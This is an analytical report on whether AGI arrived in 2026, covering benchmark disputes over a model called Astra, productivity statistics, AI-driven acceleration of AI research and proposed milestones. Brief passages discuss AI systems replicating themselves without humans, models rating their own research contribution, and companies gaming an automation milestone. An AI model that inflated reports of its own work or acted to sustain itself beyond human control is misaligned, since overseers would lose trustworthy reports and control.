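Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". In a tentative first reaction to Astra itself, he had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the puzzles it was solving, an approach he had urged AI researchers to try for years. He thought the most important unknown was how robust this ability would be outside the puzzles. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not, so some of the best-qualified sceptics at first had to judge Astra from other people's reports.

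The consultancy Forrester's post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by judging AGI by the ten tasks in his bet instead of the definition he had helped to write. The charge is only partly fair. Some of the tasks demand more than most people mean by AGI, but Marcus and Brundage published them twenty months before Astra's release, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing what the model could do. As far as he knew at the launch, no AI had managed any of the ten.

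Two researchers from the community that first used the term AGI also disagreed with Brockman. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection, that current systems need far too much text and computing power, applies to Astra at least as much as to earlier models. Goertzel could change his mind after seeing an original piece of work, but Bach would have to see a system that learned with far less text and computing power, however good Astra's answers were.

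Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's definitions. The company has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition by which to judge it. Without one, however, nobody could show that Astra wasn't AGI either.

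### What Astra could do

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the most systematic comparison of Astra with the proposed tests. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test or a threshold, and that researchers had no generally accepted test. Many of the proposed tests had never been run on Astra. For the Turing test, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

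These were some of the scores it collected:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command-line interface | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 41.4% |

A reader might think Astra superhuman from the first row alone, but would probably not let it work unsupervised on a client's accounts after seeing only the last. This is another example of jaggedness, here in one model within one week. OpenAI's previous model scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so Astra's low score there was still a large improvement.

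Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the test's makers tested the model in two ways. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in the other, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

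The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. But a person playing the games does not forget her reasoning after each move, so the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the second harness Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

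The staff of the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. Mike Knoop, one of the organisation's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They had said when they introduced the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. No score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore have confirmed Brockman's claim, although a low one would have counted against Astra. A perfect score only led the designers to make a harder test.

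OpenAI's table of results also makes it harder to argue that Astra in particular crossed a threshold. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Fable 5.1 also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by 65.0% to 57.2%. Astra was better at using computers and at mathematics. An observer who cared most about breadth of knowledge would have had at least as much reason to call Fable 5.1 AGI.

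### Mathematical proofs and everyday tasks

Mathematics provided the most striking evidence of what AI could do. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. Five days after the launch, OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, but the AGI Society warned against treating it as evidence of Astra's abilities, because a stronger model had found the proof and Astra had only translated it into Lean.

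These results bear on two of Marcus and Brundage's hardest tasks. One is to make a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human help, and the Navier–Stokes proof is a good candidate. The other is to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Astra converted one very difficult proof, which is impressive but does not show that it could convert every proof.

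Even a great proof was unlikely to settle the dispute. People who thought AGI had arrived in 2023 were already convinced. Marcus had said at the launch that he expected Astra to do best in fields where a computer can verify the answers, and mathematics is the clearest example, so another success there would have fit his prediction. A screenplay good enough to win an Oscar would have counted more against his view.

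Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, does not think that AI has reached AGI. He told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra is better at using computers, so it might have needed less help.

A system may need supervision even if it rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 22% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they often notice and correct them.

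### Three readings of the dispute

People who have followed all this can still draw three different conclusions.

Marcus, Goertzel, Bach and Walsh think that Astra was not AGI, and each can point to something that it lacked or probably lacked. If they are right, September 2026 was a false alarm that people with products to sell did much to spread, and it could still be true that the arrival of AGI would be obvious. Defenders of that claim can say that experts disagreed because there was no AGI to agree about, and that Marcus, at least, had stated his requirements beforehand.

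Others, including Brockman and Forrester, hold roughly that Astra or a model near it was AGI, and that its arrival was not obvious. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman as making the historical claim that the beginning of an era may become clear only later, although Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI". If AGI did arrive, the claim that its arrival would be obvious is false, unless its defenders deny that the doubters, who include the man who popularised the term, were competent observers. People might eventually agree in hindsight, but Brockman could not say which of three successive models had reached AGI, and later historians may find it no easier.

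The remaining possibility is that the question has no definite answer. Johnson's argument points this way, and so does Altman's remark about marketing. Different standards give different results:

| Standard | What it requires | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges mistake the machine for a person | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 |
| *Levels of AGI* | No single threshold | "Emerging" AGI by 2023 |
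| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight tasks out of ten | None at Astra's launch, as far as Marcus knew |
| Huang in March 2026 | Create a company worth $1 billion | Luria called it hypothetical in September |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No score proves AGI | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |

On this reading, the obviousness claim and the hindsight claim both fail, because whether AGI has arrived is not a single fact that observers at the time or historians afterwards could discover. Each row of the table can still have a definite answer, but Marcus and Brockman could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

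This reading explains more of the argument than the other two, because most participants accepted the published results and disagreed about what those results had to show to count as AGI. It does not explain all of the argument. Marcus wanted to know how robust Astra's abilities were, and Walsh expected it to fail at things a child can do, and a definition of AGI cannot settle those factual questions. The bet between Marcus and Brundage also has a list and a deadline, so one of them will have lost by the end of 2027, however people define AGI by then.

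## Would the effects of AGI give it away?

Two people who disagree about what Astra's test scores mean would probably agree that something had happened if half the offices in their city closed. Large effects might make AGI obvious without anyone having to define it, provided that they followed soon after the system appeared and that people outside the company that built it noticed them and worked out the cause. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to produce large effects, and economists still argue about the causes.

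### Why electricity and computers showed up late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half the earlier rate. Three years later Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, pointed out that electricity had followed the same pattern. Factories first used dynamos, which generate electricity, in the 1870s, but according to *Engines of Power* (2021), electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

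David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measure the delay using total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

Factory owners waited to electrify mainly because their old plants still worked. The large savings came only with a separate motor on every machine, which let owners put up light, single-storey buildings and repair one section without stopping the rest. But this usually made sense only in a new factory, and owners built many of those in the 1920s. Electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919, before most of the productivity gains, and nearly 80% in 1929.

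Getting the full benefit of computers also required changes in how people worked. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in American banks, cites research from 2000 on companies that invested in computers. Those that also let more of their staff make decisions had productivity gains three to five times as large as those that only bought the technology. American productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year in the mid-1990s, almost twenty years after the first mass-market personal computers, and stayed near that rate for about a decade.

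Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a new general-purpose technology can make productivity look worse at first. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises their reasoning that companies must redesign their work and build up knowledge before the gains become visible. Statisticians mostly do not count that preparation as output. Suppose a company has 100 staff who each make one unit a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. After the redesign, all 100 work in production again and make 120 units a year. Measured productivity then rises by a third, though the company is only 20% more productive than when it began. A graph of this fall and rise looks like the letter J, so economists call it the productivity J-curve.

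Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of a J-curve in AI. He told Feng (2026), whose article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* appeared in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that companies fall into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI and have not yet learned to use it. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a great deal. The average productivity gain across the three groups could be near zero even though AI is already very useful to some companies.

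Growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than any of this. Crafts and Harley estimate that British output grew about 1.4% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% a year from 1801 to 1831. The population was growing too, so output per person rose only about 0.5% a year in the later period, or 16% in thirty years. Wars and bad harvests could easily have hidden that from someone living at the time. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that output in advanced countries has grown about twenty-fold since the Industrial Revolution. Over 225 years, that averages only about 1.3% a year.

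### Labour that people can manufacture

The best argument that AGI would escape this pattern is that, unlike a dynamo, it could do much of the work of its own adoption. It would also add to the supply of labour in general, which Korinek shows with a simple model. He describes an industrial economy as

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*),

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. People can build more capital, but the number of workers grows slowly, so each extra machine eventually adds less than the last. Under AGI the equation becomes

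*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *M* stands for computers and robots that can do anything a worker can do.

A common approximation is that output is proportional to capital^0.3 times labour^0.7. Doubling capital alone then raises output by only 23%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Before AGI, a country had to wait for its population to grow to get more labour, but with AGI it could build the extra labour and pay for it out of the extra output. Suppose machines do most of the work, each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and their owners spend half of that on more machines. Output then grows by 20% a year, minus the share of machines that wears out each year, even if technology doesn't improve.

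Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do any physical work soon after AGI arrives. Without such robots, an AGI could design a million houses, but people would still have to build them, and builders would become the new bottleneck. Even so, the AGI might raise growth considerably, since a lot of work in rich countries is done at a computer.

How quickly companies adopt AI also affects what people would notice. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an improvement in AI that lets companies automate more tasks. If companies adopt it all at once, hours worked for employers fall by 4.6% immediately. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of one per cent and later recover. The immediate fall would be a national crisis, but people would struggle to distinguish the smaller one from ordinary fluctuations.

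### Research that speeds itself up

AGI might also improve the technology in Korinek's equation much faster than people can. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on making AI software more efficient, and the number of chips stays the same. When they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the one before. If it takes *k* times as much work, the doubled workforce needs *k*/2 times as long to do it.

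Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and *k* is 1.5. The second takes nine months, the third less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit into four years unless something outside the model stopped the process. If *k* is 3, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Whether AI research takes off therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Ideas also get harder to find for human researchers, but companies can't double the number of researchers they employ each time one has a good idea.

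This model leaves out experiments, which could be a bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. An AI that writes code ten times as fast would shorten the project to 55 days, making research about 1.8 times as fast. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would leave the 50 days of waiting, so faster coding alone could at most double the speed of research.

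Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the same limit for programmers. If half of their time goes to other work they can't reduce, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code they write. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. So either they can write more code without doing much more of the other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. Both are probably true to some extent.

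Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a softer bottleneck to interpret METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from better methods. If the two had contributed equally and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double progress overall. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that better methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so research labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four- to nine-fold. Because ideas also get harder to find, she thinks the true figure might now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve.

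These figures can support either side. Someone who expects rapid growth can point out that Cotra's model has no ceiling, so more AI labour would always bring faster progress. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A sceptic can reply that about ten times as much labour has only doubled the speed of progress, which suggests that computing power is already a severe constraint. The sceptic can add that the economy has many bottlenecks outside AI research, such as clinical trials and building permits, so it could grow at its usual rate for some time while AI improved very quickly.

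### What had changed by late 2026

The evidence that AI was speeding up its own development was fairly strong by then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers.

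Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. It said in its October filing that Claude, its AI model, had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings for that estimate, so the estimate depends partly on how accurately they rate their own contribution.

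AI also spread much faster than electricity, at least by number of users. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But many people who use a chatbot don't use it for much. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American companies were using AI lightly or not at all. A company may take years to reorganise around a chatbot, even if it can buy access in an afternoon.

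The job figures showed no general collapse. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists who spoke to Reuters dismissed the job losses as a blip (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

Young workers are a more likely place to find early effects, because AI can do many of the tasks that employers give to beginners. The evidence differs from country to country:

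- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no clear fall in total employment.
- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI could do little of, as Head Topics reported in November.

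The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI was reducing youth hiring, at least in Canada. It also shows why a fall in youth employment is weak evidence about AI without a comparison between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers. The American result is based on that comparison, so the Canadian one does not refute it.

Employment figures may also make AI look more harmful than it is. Esposito and Zhang found that existing American firms cut more jobs than they created between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, while new firms supplied all the net growth. By 1998, firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of jobs. Payroll statistics record lost jobs promptly but record a new firm's jobs only once it starts hiring. In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no sign that industries more exposed to language models were losing or creating jobs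 at a different rate than others. Either slow adoption or AI having no effect on jobs would produce this result.

### The productivity figures

American productivity growth looked much stronger at the end of 2026 than it had a few months before, but it had only returned to about its average postwar rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020 and revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%. But output per hour was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it had grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle and 2.2% a year since 1947.

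Economists disagreed about how much of this to credit to AI. Furman thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point of growth in total since 2019. Before the strong third quarter, Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD business school, told Feng that he could find no "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025, and that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. Carollo and colleagues concluded that the causes of most of the improvement predated generative AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers attributed much of it to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

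Even a real acceleration in productivity growth could take years to confirm. Furman expects AI to help raise growth from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. If quarterly figures typically differ from the trend by three percentage points in either direction, an economist would need 36 quarters of data, or nine years, for that one-point rise to stand out by twice the margin of error. If growth instead jumped to 10% a year, two quarters of data would leave little doubt. Economists' chances of noticing AGI through productivity therefore depend almost entirely on whether its effects would be as large as Amodei and Korinek think possible.

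Later revisions by the Bureau of Labor Statistics add to the delay. In March 2026 the Bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mostly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. Someone following the official figures closely in 2025 could therefore have missed part of the improvement.

### What outsiders could see

The strongest evidence of acceleration was also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, and it would become stronger as the evidence became more dramatic.

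Rounding can also mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate but gave readers a very different impression from the private version.

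Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as the revenue of AI companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth speeds up. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

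The main signs differ in who can see them and in what else might cause them:

| Sign | Who could see it in late 2026 | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress inside a company | Its staff and a few evaluators, with a redacted summary for everyone else | More computing power, or benchmarks that suit the new models |
| The share of code and research that AI does | The company, which decides what to publish | More code of less value |
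| Number of users | Anyone, from company announcements | Free access and curiosity |
| AI companies' revenue | Anyone, though often with a delay | One fast-growing company's larger share |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Researchers with detailed employment records | A general fall in hiring |
| Unemployment | Anyone, within weeks | A recession |
| Productivity | Anyone, but subject to later revision | Investment, or heavier use of equipment |

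Many of the visible signs of AGI would also appear if investors were wrong about AI. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) describes a report that credited AI-related developments with about a third of American growth. Furman thinks that AI still affects the economy mainly through demand, especially the building of data centres. Carollo and colleagues add that this demand raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to increase inflation. People can build data centres in expectation of AGI even if it never arrives, so these effects reflect investors' expectations of AI more than its abilities.

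### What would get the credit

Even if the effects of AGI were large and visible, people might not connect them with AGI. David and Wright, for example, attribute the productivity boom of the 1920s both to electrification and to a largely independent change in the labor market. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers good reason to choose workers more carefully and use their time better. Electric motors helped them do this, so the two causes reinforced each other, and it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed.

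David and Wright also complain that later economists and historians often overlooked the boom itself, even though productivity growth in manufacturing had risen more than fivefold. The statistics were not good enough to show it clearly until decades later. Statistical agencies now publish within weeks, so people would probably notice a similar boom today, but they could still argue about its cause for decades.

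Economists can look for a common cause by checking whether productivity has risen in a few industries or in nearly all of them. In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which David and Wright compare to dough rising evenly with yeast. Many separate inventions would more likely have produced scattered growth, like mushrooms. AGI should produce broad growth, since it could do almost any work. But in the third quarter of 2026, American manufacturing productivity was slightly lower than a year earlier, while productivity in the whole nonfarm business sector was 2.4% higher. AI might be helping offices before factories, but growth this uneven does not yet suggest a single cause across the economy.

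People can also give AI too much credit. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though its effects remain unclear in the national figures. Mihov thinks some large technology companies blamed AI for layoffs that resulted from hiring too many people during and after the pandemic. The share of American business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Under Korinek's model, the share should fall as machines replace workers, but it had been falling for most of the century, long before AI could do much office work.

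An AGI would leave better evidence than electricity did. Companies keep records of what AI agents do, and an agent that completes a whole project makes a more identifiable contribution than a motor that turns a lathe. People could credit AI with the Navier–Stokes proof without economic statistics. But most economic gains would be less conspicuous. If an AGI helped a hospital shorten its waiting lists, the managers might credit a new booking system and the staff the extra nurses, and both groups could be partly right.

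Crediting the effects to AGI in particular would be harder still. A collection of AI systems, none of them general, could put as many people out of work as one system that could do everything. If growth did reach 10% a year, AI would be the obvious explanation, since nothing else in sight could plausibly cause it. People would know that AI had transformed the economy, but they might not know when AGI had arrived. If the effects took two years to appear and the leading company released a new model every three months, it would have released eight models in that time, and no one could tell from the growth figures which was the first AGI.

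## Observations that would tell the views apart

Neither tests nor growth figures have settled whether AGI has arrived, so some people treat the continuing disagreement as evidence. Those who expect AGI's arrival to be obvious conclude that it cannot have happened yet, because people are still arguing about it. Others think the disagreement shows that AGI is near, just as friends travelling to New York agree on the direction while they are a thousand miles away and start arguing about whether to go to Brooklyn or Broadway only when they have almost arrived.

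The comparison with New York has some merit, since few people in 1990 argued about whether AGI had arrived. But people can also argue about whether a label applies because the label was always vague. Christians disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and their disagreement does not show that it is about to happen.

### What continued disagreement shows

Some invented numbers show how little anyone can learn from the dispute alone. Suppose that if AGI is absent, there is a 90% chance that experts will disagree about whether it has arrived. If AGI is present, the chance of disagreement is 5% on the view that its arrival would be obvious, and 90% on the view that people will recognise it only in hindsight. Suppose also that there are even odds that AGI is present. The chance of seeing a dispute is then:

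- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 if AGI would be obvious
- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 if people will recognise it only in hindsight

A dispute therefore favours the hindsight view by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would now give the hindsight view a 65% chance. If there is only a 10% chance that AGI is present, the dispute favours the hindsight view by 1.1 to 1.

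More years of dispute would hardly help tell the views apart. If there is a 50% chance that AGI is present, continued dispute can favor one view over the other by at most 2 to 1, because there is also a 50% chance that AGI has been absent all along, in which case both views imply the same thing.

Under the same numbers, expert disagreement should affect the two sides differently, which is why each finds it reassuring. Someone who is sure that AGI would be obvious should lower the probability that it is already here from 50% to about 5% when experts disagree, while someone who holds the hindsight view should leave it at 50%. The argument that AGI is not here because people are still arguing about it is therefore reasonable for someone who already believes AGI would be obvious, but it gives someone who holds the hindsight view no reason to agree.

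If people had another way to establish that AGI was present, a dispute would favour the hindsight view by 18 to 1. A test that left them only 80% sure would still raise the ratio to about 4 to 1. They therefore need a test that doesn't require them to agree first on whether a system is AGI.

### Milestones that avoid the label

Toner offers four milestones for people who expect AGI to bring a sudden change. Fully automated AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people might cause huge and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could do without humans. If AI were conscious, or had moral status for some other reason, people ought to treat it differently. Years may separate these milestones because AI's abilities are so uneven. If AI had instead progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met most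 definitions of AGI at about the same time.

Consciousness would be a poor test because even a system's builders do not know how to measure it, and they could train a model to claim or deny it. Adaptability is easier to measure because outsiders can give any released model unfamiliar work and see how quickly it learns, although developers can prepare a model for a known type of test.

Fully automated AI research would matter more, but outsiders would find it harder to observe. A company might agree in advance to call its research fully automated if its models kept improving at the usual rate for six months without any contribution from human researchers. Only the company and its auditors could check this. The company could also cheat, either by calling the people who still choose the experiments "supervisors" in order to meet the test, or by keeping a few unnecessary researchers in order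 to avoid meeting it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a lower threshold. They think planners who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. That share is hard to measure because it depends on what is counted. If a team spends 90 hours a week writing code and ten hours choosing which experiments to run, an AI that takes over the coding has automated 90% of the hours, but people still make every important choice. Sarma and colleagues want companies to develop standard measures, though they expect each company to hesitate to share its figures while its rivals keep theirs private.

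Another of their triggers is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. Outsiders can test this on released models, but longer projects take longer to set up and to compare with human work. The evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A trigger based on those abilities may become least reliable when planners need it.

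Toner also recommends describing vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers this to economic measures because some people who have thought hard about the subject believe AI could transform the world without producing extraordinary economic figures. No company could fake such growth in energy output. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, so four years of tenfold growth would bring the total to 200,000 terawatts, more than the Earth receives from the sun. Everyone would notice long before then, so this milestone cannot be used to test whether people would have recognised AGI when it first appeared.

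### AI that could survive without people

In early 2026 Cotra examined self-sufficiency in more detail in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The writer Dean Ball had described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine profitably. She thought it would be more useful to ask whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power stations, mine very pure quartz, and build and run the factories that turn it into chips. She thought that AI systems capable of this might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

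Self-sufficiency would be harder to fake than a test score. If AI systems could do 99 of the 100 jobs needed to keep themselves going, they might average 99% on a test of those jobs, but they would still stop running if nobody did the last one. Much of the work also happens in mines, power stations and factories, where outsiders can see whether people still work there. Nobody can run the full experiment, but the owner of a chip factory could try part of it by keeping people out for a year. Cotra nonetheless expects a period when a few people still do some of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

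Self-sufficiency depends on what people let AI do as well as on what it can do. Cotra likes this feature because it brings out a real disagreement about diffusion. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations in general to take decades to adapt. Suppose evaluators agree in 2030 that AI can run a chip factory. Cotra would be wrong if most such factories still employed thousands of people in 2040. If they had almost no workers by 2032, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong, unless they had already made an exception for the AI industry.

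### Signs that AGI is within reach

Some proposed signs are about whether AGI is near, not whether it has arrived. Levin and Maas (2020) asked in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* how anyone could tell that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be enough to build AGI. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on an atomic bomb and probably still failed, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts for engineers to solve. Ten years later the parts were known, and the project needed only about 0.4% of national income at its peak.

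Levin and Maas call the later stage a "runway". They would look for a list of the remaining problems, several ways to attack them at once, and quick feedback on what works. They would also ask how far results depend on money and equipment rather than rare talent, and how much progress a given amount of spending buys. They would watch how companies and governments behave, since these may have knowledge they keep secret. They hope such measures could provide the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said did not exist.

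Spending is the easiest sign for outsiders to see. In 2020 no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that AGI was not yet within reach. They thought only a few wealthy governments could afford a full effort. AI companies now raise tens of billions of dollars, so by this reasoning well-informed investors think AGI may be close.

But investors can be wrong. Levin and Maas themselves mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, in which DARPA, the American military research agency, misjudged how near something like AGI was and spent about $100 million a year pursuing it from 1983 to 1993. A company that needs money also has a reason to seem closer to AGI than it is.

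A list of the remaining problems would be better evidence, because it requires agreement about the goal. Levin and Maas think the goal would have to be about as clear as setting off an atomic bomb, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI can have a goal that clear. If rival companies published similar lists and agreed beforehand on what would count as finishing, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The lack of a list would prove less, because Levin and Maas allow that one unexpected discovery might produce AGI without any runway.

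### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on any definition of AGI (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

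Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also proposes limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Altman and Brockman supported the idea and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

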